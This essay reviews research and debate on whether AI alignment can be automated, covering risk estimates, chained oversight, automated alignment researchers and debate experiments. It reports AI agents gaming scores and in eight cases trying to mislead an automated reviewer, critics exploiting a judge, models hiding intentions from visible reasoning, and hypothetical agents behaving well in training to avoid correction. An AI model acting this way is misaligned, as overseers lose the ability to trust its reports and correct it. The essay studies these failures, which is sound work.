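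| Route to misalignment | Estimate in 2024 | Hubinger's view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text is enough to produce a misaligned model | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned persona | 10–15% | It has happened, but in forms that are easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world produces an agent with its own long-term goals | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and hardly tested |

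The last route starts with tasks such as running a business for profit, which reward a model for gathering money and influence over a long period. Enough training of this kind might produce an agent with lasting goals of its own. The agent would have a reason to behave well during training, because developers would change its goals if it behaved badly. Once it always behaved well, there would be no bad behaviour for training on results to correct.

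These percentages are one person's judgement, and the largest is for the route with the least evidence for or against it. There is more evidence about personas. Misaligned personas seen by late 2025 were easy to catch, partly because the models wrote their bad intentions in their visible reasoning. Developers can no longer count on this, because GPT-6 Astra could leave such intentions out of its visible reasoning.

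### When a failure allows no second attempt

An older objection, associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that AI developers may not be able to learn from failures as steam engineers learned from explosions. A system powerful enough to take control from people would not let them correct it, so developers would have to align the first such system without having tested their methods on one.

Researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough, rejects this. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes his argument that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes. He does not expect any new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far followed a very smooth trend.

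His reply is convincing as long as each model is only a little more capable than the last. Leike warns that this may change, because AI systems are starting to do AI research, which could leave much less time to solve the hard problems. Slow progress also helps only if people notice the failures. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute give a version of the objection that doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability. Scientists usually correct their errors because later experiments expose them. But a company that wrongly concludes a model is safe may deploy it before anyone discovers the error, and the harm could be catastrophic.

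An engineer can also limit the harm any one failure can do. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine a slightly superhuman research agent in a data centre with no outside connection. It works on a question for, say, 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the whole data centre. Their safety argument still holds if a small share of the papers are bad, as long as none can do serious damage. Ten misleading papers out of 1,000 would be tolerable if each wasted a few days of work, but not if one led the developers to deploy a dangerous successor.

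The sketch also assumes that the agent did not hold back during training to prevent certain behaviour from being reinforced, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. Buhl and colleagues say a strong safety argument of this kind is not currently possible.

### Can each generation check the next?

The optimists propose to supervise superhuman systems by proceeding in small steps. People check a model that is roughly their equal at research, that model helps them check a slightly better one, and so on. The capability gap stays small at each step, but there can be many steps. If each of ten steps independently has a 99% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound is about 90%.

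Bowkis and colleagues argue that the chain could fail even if no model tries to sabotage it. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can verify success, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. People can easily judge some fuzzy tasks, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but it is harder to judge how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a much larger one. An overall safety assessment depends on many of these harder judgements.

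A model trained on human approval will learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. In the reading and programming experiments, people accepted wrong answers from models trained this way. Models can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to the model under test that the evaluation is about scheming.

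Combining the evidence is also difficult, because research by related models may depend on the same mistaken assumption. Suppose the initial probability that a new model is scheming is 20%, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.02%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten share a mistaken assumption, in which case they would report the same results whether or not the model is scheming. The probability then falls only to about 2.5%, a hundred times higher than with independent papers, and a thousand more papers of the same kind would barely reduce it.

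A reader commenting on Leike's essay adds that people cannot pick out the fuzzy judgements and check only those. Even when a model writes ordinary research code, it chooses what to plot and which patterns to mention, so the same subtle error could run through all its work. Human scientists cope with this because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other.

Leike proposes several ways to get around fuzzy tasks. Researchers could write a detailed rubric, let models optimise against it, and repair it whenever the models exploit a flaw. Models could also try many ideas, even unpromising ones, and then repeat the most interesting experiments many times. Repetition would rule out chance results, but not a shared error if the same model designed and interpreted every experiment.

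Leike also concedes that his team spent much of 2025 on scalable oversight for hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. They don't know why, though they suspect that the fuzzy tasks with available labels don't benefit from reasoning. He classes automated alignment research as a hard fuzzy task, but says that many parts of it are measurable. Two experiments from 2026 tested how far models can get on those parts.

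### Automated researchers on measurable problems

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied how well a strong model can learn from a weaker one. The set-up stands in for people supervising a system more capable than they are. The team, which included Leike, used the measure

performance gap recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

The ceiling here is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, so a score of 1 means that the weak model's labels worked as well as correct ones.

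The main task was to choose the better of two chat answers, which is what a reward model does. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The best method also worked on mathematics and code, while another worked on mathematics but not on code. When the team applied one of the agents' top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, results improved by only half a point, which could have been chance.

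The agents also found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team repaired the test. The researchers could recognise the tricks because they had the correct labels and understood the agents' methods. Anyone using the same agents on a question with no known answer would have at most a score to judge the work by.

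In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy, in small models. An earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the results by fault. The best method for each fault closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, and also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Optimising against a single benchmark did not produce a method that generalised, which supports using several tests.

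The agents beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults they worked on. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers each had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing the result, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

Their last experiment comes closest to one generation of models aligning the next. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some, but not most, of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best attempt had closed 65% of the safety gap using only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. That is impressive for a weaker model, but the two were very close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index. Sonnet 5 was also optimising against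 the automated audit that supplied the final score.

A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed in the main experiments. In most cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. The true number may be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the model that confirmed suspected cases. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to faults that people can already measure, and say that an agent has nothing to optimise against when a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

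### Debate with a weaker judge

Other researchers try to make difficult answers easier to check. In a method called debate, one model argues for an answer, another looks for flaws, and a weaker judge decides. The researchers hope that checking a reported flaw takes less ability than finding it.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind during reinforcement learning. A Gemini model solved mathematics problems, and a smaller Gemini model set the reward by judging whether each answer was correct. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which received a reward of 1 − r when the solver received r. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

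| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the loss caused by the judge's errors. Its effect later in training matters more. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, the usual pattern of overoptimisation. Adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak for many more steps. This would be valuable on tasks without known answers, where developers cannot tell when to stop training.

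However, debate introduced a new way to exploit the judge. In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this, but left less room to explain a subtle flaw. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, the critic would probably end up exploiting the judge. The judge was also not far behind the policy, since it could solve 67% of the problems itself, so the experiment provides little evidence about a much wider gap.

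In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a judge, using programming problems and abstract visual puzzles. For three of five pairs of models, adding a critic raised the judge's macro-F1 (which here gives equal weight to right and wrong answers) by 7 to 16 points. Judges improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong answers. There was no benefit for the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critique to read.

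A single critique gave nearly all the benefit of debate, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could check both conditions before relying on debate. The conditions may become harder to meet as models improve, because a stronger critic finds more flaws but a judge that falls too far behind cannot verify them. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games. Debate did best at a fixed gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

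People may use debates differently from AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false claim, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one claim, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. Combining several people's answers by weighted voting after a debate raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

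This helps people who know little about a subject, but guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a reward signal that is wrong 42% of the time is very poor. The AI judges knew more to begin with and benefited less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall may be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve the results. A debate that works with one AI judge might fail with another, which is a problem for plans that remove people from the process, including the one Kenton and colleagues tested.

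### What would change each side's mind

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Leike describes alignment in January 2026 as "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what models produced. He compares the later problem to optimising against a test that developers cannot look at or fully trust. Bowman expects his assumptions to start failing once systems are substantially superhuman. Hubinger calls building automated alignment researchers a very good plan.

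The remaining disagreement is about timing and who does the difficult work. Leike thinks current methods can probably last until automated researchers are ready to take over. Hubinger replies that the hard problems may arrive while research still needs a lot of human effort, and that aligning the automated researcher may require solving some of them first. He also argues that a company racing its competitors may have no time left at the end, and that people who have never worked on these problems won't know what to ask the automated researcher to do. Barak, despite his optimism, agrees that the problems cannot wait. He expects alignment to need many rounds of experiments, and he expects AI to help with them but not to be a "magic bullet".

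Some observations would be strong evidence against the optimists. Barak says that if models became schemers, even measuring their alignment would be hard, and Bowman would change plans if retraining kept failing in the same way. Bowman also proposes a direct test, in which researchers who know all the safeguards build a misaligned model to get past them. Success would show that the safeguards are inadequate, but failure would support the plan only modestly, because the researchers can build only a few of the many possible misaligned models.

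In January 2026, according to Transformer, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. He had found current models more aligned than he expected. Hubinger was also impressed by current models, but thinks they are evidence mainly about the easy cases.

Evidence about long tasks should change his view more. He wants researchers to train experimental models on such tasks now, before companies do so on a large scale, and see whether they develop hidden goals. If the models rarely did, or if methods that examine their internal activity reliably exposed the goals, his largest estimate would be harder to defend. He hopes these methods will keep working as models improve, since a more capable model can act better during a test without necessarily being better at hiding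 its internal activity.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing automated research on questions that scientists settled only after a model's training data ends. The model would have to weigh the evidence without access to the outcome, and people could then compare its confidence with the outcome. They also propose using tasks that only experts can judge to measure how much a method such as debate helps non-experts. Good results on both tests would make it more reasonable to trust a model's safety assessment. But both tests rely on questions that somebody can answer, so developers would need a separate reason to believe that the same methods work on questions nobody can answer.
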